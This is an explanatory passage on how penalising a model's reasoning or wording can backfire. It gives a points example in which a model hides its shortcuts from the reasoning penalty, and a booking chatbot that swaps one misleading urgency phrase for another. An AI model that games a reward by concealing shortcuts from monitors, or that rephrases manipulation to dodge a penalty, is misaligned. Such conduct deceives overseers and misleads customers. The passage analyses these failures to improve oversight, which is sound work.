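Penalizing a model's reasoning can easily teach it to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Suppose an honest attempt earns 6 points, a shortcut earns 10, and the model loses 5 points if it discusses the shortcut in its reasoning. A shortcut it discusses then earns 5 points, less than the honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still earns 10. Raising the penalty does not help, because the penalty never applies to unmentioned shortcuts.

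A penalty on the wording of a chatbot's replies can fail in the same way, though the Google run does not show how often this happens. The risk depends on whether the words themselves cause the harm or are only a sign of it. A slur is itself harmful, so a chatbot that stops using it has become less harmful. But if the booking agent loses points for the phrase "only one table left", it can switch to "this place is filling up fast", which misleads the customer just as much. A measure of what the customer comes to believe, like the one Abdulhai and colleagues used, can penalise both phrases.
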